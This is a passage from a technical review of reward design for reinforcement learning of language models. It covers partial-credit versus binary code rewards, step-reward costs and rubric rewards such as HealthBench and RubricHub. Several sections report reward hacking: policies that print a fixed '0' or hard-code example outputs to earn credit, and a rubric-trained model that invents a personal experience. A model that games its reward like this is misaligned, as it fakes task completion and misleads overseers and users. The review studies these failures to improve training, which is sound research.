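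They tried two fixes with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, sorting each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard based on the results of three models, including the untrained DeepSeek model. It reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16, slightly below the binary reward on both. The second used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as training with the binary reward throughout.

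### Giving rare tests more weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that the raw pass rate can do worse than a binary reward, but they blame the number of easy tests. Before training, they had the model Qwen3-8B attempt problems from TACO, a large collection of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one. Training made the imbalance worse as the model learned to pass tests of medium difficulty.

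They write partial credit as a weighted sum over tests. If *p*ᵢⱼ is 1 when rollout *i* passes test *j* and 0 otherwise, *w*ⱼ is the weight of the test, and ρⱼ is the share of the group's rollouts that pass it, then the gap between a rollout's reward and the group mean is

$$r_i - \mu = \sum_j w_j \,(p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

Wang and colleagues argue that easy tests dominate the mean because there are so many of them, so a program beats the mean mostly by passing more easy tests than other programs do. They call this "cardinality bias". The formula narrows the claim somewhat, because a test that every rollout passes has *p*ᵢⱼ = ρⱼ = 1 and drops out, however many such tests there are. The bias comes from tests that most rollouts pass and a few fail, since a hundred of those can outweigh ten tests that separate strong attempts from weak ones.

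Their method, VeRPO, reduces a test's weight when many rollouts pass it and again when many other tests are about equally easy:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j)}$$

Here *N̂*(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests with a success rate near ρⱼ. An example from the paper has 100 easy tests, which 95% of rollouts pass, and 10 hard tests, which 20% pass. The table adds the plain pass rate for comparison. The weighted rewards can exceed 1, so only the order within a column matters.

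| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Pass rate | Weighted by difficulty only | Weighted by difficulty and count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.82 | 13.5 | 0.13 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.8 | 0.41 |

In the difficulty-only column, an easy test has less than a quarter of the weight of a hard one, but program A still scores higher because there are so many easy tests. Dividing by the count puts program B ahead. The example depends on the assumption that B should score higher, even though B fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes, and only training results can support that assumption.

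VeRPO adds the advantage from this weighted reward to the advantage from a binary reward, without dividing either by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems with 10 rollouts each. The policy wrote a single program per problem in one setting, and in the other it had up to four attempts and saw the results of running its program after each.

With a single attempt, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. With several attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points, and the gain on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces was 8.83 points. The paper also compares different versions, all with several attempts, which lets us break down the gain in that setting. The last column is the plain average of five benchmarks, including the two shown.

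| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 | 51.5 |
| Binary, VeRPO's version | 30.64 | 34.68 | 52.5 |
| Pass rate | 29.64 | 29.41 | 50.7 |
| Pass rate plus VeRPO's binary | 32.00 | 35.75 | 53.1 |
| Difficulty weights plus VeRPO's binary | 30.57 | 35.11 | 52.0 |
| Difficulty and count weights | 31.14 | 37.62 | 53.7 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 | 55.0 |

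VeRPO's version of the binary reward gives a smaller reward to solutions that take more attempts. Without any partial credit, that version accounts for about 3 of the 8.83 points on Codeforces, and the weighted partial credit adds the other 5.8 or so.

These results agree with Li and colleagues' on the points that both groups tested. The pass rate alone scores lower than the standard binary reward on three of the five benchmarks. Adding the pass rate to VeRPO's binary reward improves the average by only about half a point, and weighting tests by difficulty alone doesn't help. Li and colleagues never corrected for the number of similar tests or used the pass rate and the binary reward at the same time, so the evidence in the two papers doesn't conflict.

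The size of VeRPO's gain is less certain. Li and colleagues' policies wrote one program per problem, so the gain to compare with theirs is the 1.26 points from the single-attempt setting, which is small compared with the differences between identical runs in *Agnostics*. In the setting with several attempts, VeRPO scores each program separately, while the binary reward treats the whole series as one success or failure. Some of the larger gain there may therefore come from crediting the right attempt rather than from ranking failed programs well. A second set of runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B gained an average of 3.53 points, so the improvement is less likely to have been luck with one model.

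Reweighting the tests can help only when the better program passes some test that the worse one fails. Suppose the brute-force program from Li and colleagues' example passes every test that the more promising program passes, and some others. Then no choice of positive weights can put the promising program ahead, because each extra test passed adds to the score.

### Credit for running without an error

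Unlike a pass rate, some rewards give credit to programs that pass no tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues wanted to train models in programming languages with little training data, such as Lua, Fortran and OCaml, where many early programs don't run. They tried giving 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and 1 to a program that passed every test.

Two Qwen3-4B models trained this way on Lua scored 13.33% and 15.62% on 105 held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 24.76% for a model trained with the binary reward. On the Lua version of LiveCodeBench, they scored 18.57% and 20.16%. The binary model scored 23.00% there, but that was the best of three identical runs, the weakest of which scored 19.87%. The evidence of harm therefore comes mainly from the Codeforces result and from what the models wrote.

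During training, the average reward from the 0.2 rewards rose faster than the reward from correct programs. The policy often labeled its answer a "draft" and then produced a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the example tests shown in the prompt, and the policy learned to hard-code the expected outputs. They went back to the binary reward.

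Simple arithmetic shows why printing "0" paid off. Suppose a serious attempt at a problem is correct with probability *s* and crashes, times out or fails to compile with probability *c*. Otherwise it runs and prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is *s* + 0.2(1 − *s* − *c*), while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 every time. The trivial program earns more whenever

$$s < \frac{c}{4}$$

Partial credit can reward a safe method more than a risky one. A policy whose programs are correct 5% of the time and crash 40% of the time earns 0.16 on average by trying and 0.2 by giving up. Crashes can easily outnumber successes four to one in an unfamiliar language, so the incentive to give up is greatest on the problems for which the designer added the credit.

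*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a much larger reward for the same behaviour. In its benchmark of existing models, about 60% of failed programs printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing, often after computing the answer. The paper uses a staged scale designed to reward each step towards a working program.

| What the program does | Reward for function |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
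| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × *k*/*T* |

A program that prints "0" earns 0.6 on this scale, and passing every test adds only 0.4. If a crashing program still parses and earns 0.2, the trivial program earns more on average than a serious attempt whenever crashes are more common than full successes, ignoring any tests that a wrong program happens to pass. Security makes up 40% of the complete reward and is scored with Bandit, a tool that scans code for risky patterns. A one-line print statement earns all of that 40%, so the trivial program's total is 0.76 out of 1 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4).

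Sijwali and Saha don't report whether their policy learned to do this, and their pilot is too small to settle it. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested it on 20 prompts. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of the programs parsed, compared with 15%, 25% and 60% after three versions of the training. In the 60% version, one program out of 20 passed at least one test. They left a comparison with a binary reward for future work.

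The paper's average rewards also don't fit the staged scale. If 45% of programs parse and all of them pass the security scan, the average total reward should be at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.40. The evaluation must have scored function in some other way, so those averages can't show whether the model was progressing through the stages.

Both designs reward signs of progress that a program can produce without attempting the problem. They differ in the size of that reward, which determines how often a policy must succeed before real attempts become worthwhile. Under GRPO, even a small reward can have a large effect because dividing by the standard deviation scales it up.

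### What developers chose, and why

Among developers who trained larger models or used harder tasks, some chose partial credit and others chose binary rewards, and few published a comparison. Agentica and Together AI trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview on 24,000 programming problems with a binary reward. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without writing better programs. The hard-coded outputs in *Agnostics* are an example of such hacking.

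The Decoder reports that on problems with many tests, the DeepCoder reward required a program to pass only the 15 hardest. This removes most of the easy tests that worry Wang and colleagues, but those tests rarely change a binary reward, since a program that passes the hardest tests usually passes the easy ones too. The more likely benefit is less time spent running code.

Xiaomi chose partial credit for MiMo. According to Li and colleagues, the MiMo reward groups tests by difficulty and gives credit for each part of a problem solved, to get a training signal from hard problems. The MiMo team evaluated this reward only briefly. Li and colleagues based their difficulty weights on it, but Xiaomi hadn't published all the details, so the failure of those weights doesn't prove that MiMo's version failed.

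The best case for partial credit in code comes from problems that the starting model cannot solve at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic families of programming problems, some of which the starting models fail even with many attempts. Training starts with a dense reward, which Li and colleagues identify as the pass rate, and then switches to a binary one. After a long stretch with almost no reward, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The paper also explores other aids, such as replaying earlier successes and ordering the problems from easy to hard, so the early partial credit may not be the only cause of the jump.

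Li and colleagues' two-stage variant followed almost the same schedule and gained nothing. The starting points may explain the difference. Their policy could already solve most of the training problems, so it could learn from those successes without partial credit. The problems within a DELTA family are also closely related, so a method the policy discovers on one can carry over to the rest. The 774 problems that neither of Li and colleagues' runs solved came from many different contests, and learning to solve one may not help much with the others.

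### The price of rewarding each step

Some dense rewards score the steps within a response, which is more precise than a pass rate but can take far more computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this extra computation in mathematics in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and set each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in writing before running it.

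The reward examined most closely is computed by cutting a solution at five points. The policy writes four different endings from each cut, and the share that reach the right answer estimates how promising the solution was at that point. A passage that raises the estimate gets extra credit, and one that lowers it loses some. This addresses a limitation of GRPO, which treats every token in a response alike. However, the endings are used only to compute the score and are then discarded, though they made up 91% of all the tokens the policy generated.

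Which method looks better depends on what the comparison holds equal. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the step reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO completed 584 updates to the step reward's 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. Generating endings in large batches takes less time per token than training on them, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at equal training time, and ordinary GRPO still finished 7.8 points ahead.

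Versions that needed less compute reduced the deficit but did not eliminate it. With one ending per cut instead of four, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. A separate study gave four step-reward methods the training time ordinary GRPO needed to use its full token budget. None beat GRPO, and the closest two trailed by 1.1 points, though one of those two deficits was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Another approach used no extra tokens. It trained a small predictor to estimate how promising each partial solution was. One form of it finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 behind at equal time, because fitting the predictor increased training time by almost a quarter.

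Singh and colleagues found that the direction of a single update poorly predicts the result of training. The part of the step reward's update that ordinary GRPO could not have produced pointed closely towards higher accuracy. But when they gave the step reward a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the direction still looked nearly perfect. Li and colleagues' probe of single updates therefore offers a plausible explanation for their result, but the evidence for the result itself comes from the full training runs.

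Singh and colleagues also found that tuning the baseline can match a small gain from a new method. With the reward left binary, training on prompts that the policy was expected to solve about half the time added 1.7 points of accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO did just as well on Qwen3-0.6B. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used one learning rate for both kinds of reward, so a difference of a point or two between their runs could be due to that rate suiting one reward better than the other.

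Pass rates avoid the extra computation of step rewards because they need no additional text from the policy. The verifier already has to run the tests to compute the binary reward, and the pass rate comes from the same results. Wang and colleagues found that their more elaborate weighting added 0.10 seconds per training step, less than 0.02% of the total time. Comparing the two rewards after equal numbers of updates is therefore close to comparing them at equal compute, provided that the responses stay about the same length.

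Computing a pass rate does require running somewhat more code, because the verifier needs the result of every test, while for a binary reward it can stop at the first failure. Problems in LeetCodeDataset have about 100 tests on average, and Li and colleagues allowed at least 10 seconds per test. At that limit, a program that hangs on all 100 tests would occupy a processor for almost 17 minutes if the tests ran one after another, compared with 10 seconds if the verifier stopped at the first failure. Running the extra tests still costs much less than generating ten times as many tokens, because the tests need only ordinary processors and can run in parallel.

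## How is a rubric turned into a reward when nothing can check the answer?

A computer can check a program by running tests, but it can't check an answer about a drug dose that way. A good answer has several parts, and two doctors may word each part differently. *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, set out the method of scoring such answers that most later work builds on.

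### From a reference answer to a score

The method starts with questions that already have a reference answer, written by an expert or by a stronger model. Gunjal and colleagues gathered about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) reads each question and its reference answer, then writes the criteria. The model is told to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and it averaged 7.5.

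Each criterion has to be usable without outside knowledge. For example, a criterion about a drug's dose states the dose itself, because "Recommends the correct dose" would leave the judge to work it out. The rubric then contains the relevant expertise from the reference answer, and the judge only has to compare the response with each criterion.

The generator also labels each criterion as essential (a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid), important (key reasoning), optional (helpful extras) or a pitfall (a common mistake). It proposes numerical weights too, but the experiments instead use a fixed weight for each label, with the same values as in the example of the feverish baby.

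In one published example, a 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but doctors should begin with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. Suppose a response calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it.

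| Criterion, shortened | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate deficit | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
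| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The response meets criteria worth 1.7 out of 5.3, so its reward is 0.32. During training, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B) is given only the question and writes 16 responses. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores all 16, and GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. If the mean is 0.55, the update makes this response less likely, including its correct calculation. Training lasted 300 steps.

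The table rewords the pitfall because the original, though titled "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", describes a response that does *not* mention the risks. Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrase pitfalls positively, yet they instruct the generator to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which often produces a description of the mistake. If a judge took the original text literally and the weight stayed at +0.9, the formula would reward the mistake that the pitfall was written to penalize. The dangerous response above would rise to 0.49, and a perfect response that warned of the risks would fall from 1 to 0.83. Gunjal and colleagues may have rewritten such criteria before training, and their science example does have a positively phrased pitfall.

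### Separate verdicts or one rating

Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways to turn a rubric into a single number. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts, Σ*w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ. If the only criterion is whether the response matches the known answer, this is the ordinary binary reward.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

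$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = f(x, y, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

Here *f* is the judge, *x* the prompt, *y* the response, and *d*ⱼ the text of criterion *j* out of *k*. Implicit aggregation drops the numerical weights and lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts. It also takes less compute. With 16 rollouts and 7.5 criteria, it needs 16 ratings per question, while explicit aggregation needs about 120 verdicts.

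Judging each criterion separately can reduce noise in the reward. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and the criteria have equal weight, averaging over *M* criteria divides the variance of the noise by *M*. Errors that the criteria share, such as those from a general bias toward confident prose, don't average out.

In the experiments, however, the implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. Another possible reason is that a judge that sees the whole rubric can rate a response 2 out of 10 for recommending five times the safe dose, whatever else it gets right, while the weighted sum always gives credit for the correct calculation. The explicit version is still easier to inspect, since you can trace a low score to particular criteria. The weighted sum is still the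 default in later work, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), although researchers have proposed many other aggregation rules.

### How HealthBench scores a response

The main test of the medical models was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the physicians who wrote its criteria came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the project took 11 months.

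Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, gives two examples. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections adds 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one subtracts 8. About 30% of the criteria in the paper's sample of questions were negative.

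A grader model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides which criteria apply to the response. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the maximum a response could earn. A response that earns 7 points and loses 8, out of a possible 20, scores −0.05. The overall result is the average score over conversations, each weighted equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

Gunjal and colleagues' training reward adds weight for avoiding a mistake, while HealthBench subtracts points for making one. In the earlier example of the feverish baby, an empty reply would earn 0.9 / 2.9, or 0.31, just for not recommending aspirin. With a subtracted penalty it would earn 0. Under GRPO the two rules are nevertheless equivalent. Let *G* be the weight of the ordinary criteria that a response meets and *B* the weight of the mistakes it makes, and let *P* and *N* be the most that *G*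 and *B* could be. The two rewards are

$$\frac{G + N - B}{P + N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{G - B}{P}$$

*P* and *N* are the same for every response to a prompt, so the two rewards differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which don't change GRPO's advantages. This equivalence fails if negative scores are raised to 0, as in the version of the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), because a bad response and a much worse one can then tie.

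Physicians don't always agree on whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Most cases had two verdicts, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them. That is less than chance would predict, since 77% of all verdicts were "met" and two physicians voting at random at that rate would split on about 35%.

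Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Gaps in the conversation, such as missing context or an ambiguous question, multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-specified prompts might therefore help more than better-trained graders, though Borgohain and Mariathas find that these gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

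They also found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses but split on borderline ones. The analysis partly builds in this result, because it measures quality by the same votes. If the pattern is real, it matters for training. The 16 responses one policy gives to a question tend to be similar, so GRPO has to rank them on the kind of small differences that physicians disagree about.

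The grader model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and equals 1 when two graders always agree. On a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues measured 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 between one physician and another. OpenAI's own figure for the model was 0.709. But the verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed cover only 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians had validated for use across many conversations. Agreement could be lower on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

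### What the rubrics added

With implicit aggregation, the trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy trained on a direct 1–10 rating, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains. In a related experiment on part of HealthBench, a policy trained on direct ratings scored 23.9%, so a 31% gain would be about 7 percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues had reported a 28% gain on HealthBench in the first version of the paper, in July 2025.

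The size of the gain also varies with the judge. In another comparison on synthetic medical data, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges. Rubrics beat direct ratings with every judge, by between 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 4.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter one. With GPT-4o-mini, rubrics scored 27.9% and direct ratings scored 25.3%, a relative gain of 10%.

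The baseline in these comparisons is a judge's unguided opinion. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a policy on a verified pass/fail reward, so their results can't show whether partial credit beats binary scoring. A pass/fail reward would have been easy to construct for some of the science questions. For example, the entire reference answer to one question is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so a judge could have given a response 1 if it agreed and 0 if it didn't.

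GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. The baseline policy was trained with the same judge, which removes part of the resulting bias, but that judge graded its answers without a list of criteria. The rubric-trained policy's answers were graded against a list, as they are in HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain may come from practice with that grading format. The GPQA-Diamond gain is much smaller, but it avoids this problem because the score depends on choosing the right option.

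To find out which part of the method matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held back 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric rows below use implicit aggregation.

| Training method | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
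| Synthetic rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by humans | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge something to compare the response with produces the largest gain. Showing it a reference answer adds 7.8 points over direct rating, and showing it a rubric written without a reference adds 8.1. Turning the reference answer into criteria adds another 4.2 points over showing the answer itself. Fine-tuning the policy to copy expert answers gave the worst result in the table, so using those answers to write criteria worked better than training the policy to imitate them.

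The weakest rubric method scored 32.0% and the rating with a reference answer scored 31.7%, though Gunjal and colleagues describe even that rubric method as "significantly" better. Differences of about a point mean little here, because they report 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same configuration. By that standard, synthetic rubrics written with a reference answer did about as well as human rubrics. This could reduce the work for experts, who still have to supply knowledge but can do so by writing one good answer instead of a dozen criteria.

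Changing the details of the rubric had only small effects on the score. Using only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes, so the pitfalls it writes may miss the errors that the policy makes. Pitfalls with the wrong sign would also explain why they didn't help.

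The choice of model to write the rubrics made a moderate difference. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, while those of five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Scores didn't closely follow the size of the model writing the rubrics, since rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a slightly higher score than those from the 32-billion-parameter version.

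A separate test examined the judge alone, with no training run. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, a model made a deliberately worse copy of an answer that clinicians had approved, and judges of several sizes scored both. Judges of every size preferred the original more often when given a rubric, and small judges improved most. The test somewhat favors rubrics, because the worse copies often lack a warning or a specific detail, which is what a rubric lists, and because the approved answers were probably also the reference answers used to create the best-performing rubrics.

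### Checklists drawn from the instruction

Many requests have no reference answer but state their own requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations into lists of yes/no questions. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

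They tried two ways of writing the lists. In the first, a model extracts requirements directly from the instruction, and these tend to repeat the instruction's wording. In the second, four small models answer the instruction, with varying success, and a larger model is then asked to list every way a response could fail. Policies trained on the second kind of list met all the constraints in 75.3% of cases on the instruction-following benchmark FollowBench, compared with 72.8% for the first kind. The two did equally well on another benchmark, InFoBench.

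The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each item from 0 to 100 25 times, and the scores are averaged. If a program can check the item exactly, for instance whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's average score. The response's score is the weighted average of its item scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues used this score in direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. Before training, they sampled two responses per instruction and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. DPO then trained the model to prefer the better response in each pair, using the score only to determine which one was better, so the score's exact size had no effect on the update.

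Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns below measure whether responses meet stated constraints, and the last two give the win rate against a GPT-4 model.

| Source of the preference | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a learned reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
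| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The reward in the second row is closest to Gunjal and colleagues' direct rating, and training on it made the model slightly worse. Training with the same judge and a checklist improved the model on every benchmark. The learned reward model did better on general conversation, especially on AlpacaEval, but worse on FollowBench. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it picked the better response more often than the checklist did. Accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward will train a policy.

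With 25 scores per item, scoring took about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training took about three. Using five scores per item cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept most of the improvement.

A checklist written from the instruction alone can contain only what the instruction implies or what the model writing it already knows. That is enough for a request for three paragraphs in a formal tone. But the criterion that the man with acidosis should receive about 150 mEq at first came from the reference answer, and a model working without that answer would not reliably produce it.

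### Automated generation at scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used strong models to supply that knowledge. They generated rubrics in three stages for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. In the first stage, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, separately write criteria after reading the question, a sample response and a set of principles, such as avoiding overlap between criteria. In the second, a model merges their lists and removes duplicates and contradictions. In the third, a model studies two of the best responses and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an edge case efficiently.

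The third stage addresses flat rollout groups, which become more common as the policy learns to meet the general criteria. The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing, and the large model Qwen3-235B scores only about 0.6 on them. *RubricHub* makes the criteria harder once, before training starts, while some newer methods revise them during training.

The reward is the same weighted sum as in explicit aggregation, with programs checking criteria such as word counts and a judge checking the rest. To compare the rubrics, Li, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice on the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, once with the original rubrics and once with regenerated ones. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the regenerated ones.

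The three-stage procedure probably accounts for only part of this gain. In a separate experiment on their own medical questions, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step led to a score of 60.9. Adding the principles and sample responses raised it to 63.8, merging several models' lists raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2, for a total gain of 5.3 points. The two experiments used different questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of the 14-point gap seems to come from replacing GPT-4o, which wrote the original medical rubrics, with newer models.

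Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that including penalties for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attributed the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria and left penalties out. Whether a criterion is written as a reward or a penalty can therefore affect results even when the two are equivalent in the formula.

Their best model, which has 14 billion parameters, was trained first on GPT-5.1 responses that scored well on the rubrics and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 from 2025, but only 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7. Rubric training had made the model very good at writing answers that meet physicians' criteria, but had not brought its knowledge of science up to GPT-5's level.

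### One list for every question

A single rubric used for every question takes the least work to write. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria for whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than rubrics written for each question. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes that are likely in answering it. A criterion that requires "correct information" also leaves the hard part to the judge, which must determine what is correct, such as the right dose in a medical question.

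Tests of rubrics as graders support this. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written criteria for a specific question picked out the better of two responses more accurately than coarser criteria did. As a compromise, *Health-SCORE* groups similar criteria into one shared list for health questions. Some items, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, apply widely, while others, such as calling for a combination therapy, apply only occasionally. A shared list therefore still needs a way to select the items that fit each question.

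General criteria can be useful alongside specific ones. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. They then added one criterion to every list, at the maximum weight, which asks whether the response addresses the request directly, stays on topic, and has a suitable tone.

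## Which kinds of task do rubric rewards reach, and how large are the gains?

Researchers have used rubric rewards to train policies that write fiction, compile research reports with citations, plan experiments, follow instructions with dozens of constraints and do office work through software tools. On benchmarks that a judge grades, scores typically rise by 4 to 16 points. On tests with known answers, the gains are smaller and some scores fall. Nearly all of these figures compare a policy before and after rubric training, so they can't show whether another reward would have worked equally well.

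### Creative writing and tone

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 prompts, using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The paper does not clearly name the judge.

Many of the criteria are matters of taste. In a rubric for plain storytelling, for example, the judge rates voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5, and the criteria include short sentences, physical detail and restrained emotion.

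The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Over a third of that gain came from a 13-point rise on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing rather than how well it writes. The average gain on the other six was 3.9 points. The policy gained 4.1 and 4.5 points on the two writing benchmarks and 6.2 on a test of emotional intelligence.

One published example suggests that the storytelling rubric is a loose constraint. The prompt asked the model when it had felt most alive. The untrained model replied that it has no such experiences and invited the user to share one. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache". The trek is invented, and the prose is ornate and far less restrained than the rubric specifies. No criterion in the rubric covers whether a first-person claim is true.

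Huang and colleagues also found that creative criteria and strict instructions can conflict. A policy trained only on creative and empathetic tasks lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and Collie, while one trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on the test of emotional intelligence. They therefore trained the final model in two stages: first on strict constraints, then on creative tasks. It gained 4.5 points on Collie but still lost 1.9 on IFEval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), from another team, found the same trade-off in the released model, which did better than its starting model on the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard but worse on IFEval and IFBench, another instruction-following test.

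### Research reports with citations

A deep research model searches the web repeatedly and writes a long answer with sources. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B for this task. A fixed rubric suits the task poorly because a rollout may find relevant facts that the rubric's writer never saw, so their method adds criteria as training proceeds.

Before training starts, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write an initial set of criteria that stays in use throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a question, including the pages they found, and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful things that a rollout found and the rubric lacks, while negative criteria penalise unwanted behaviour, such as copying web pages word for word so that the citations match perfectly. A smaller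 model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each rollout 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

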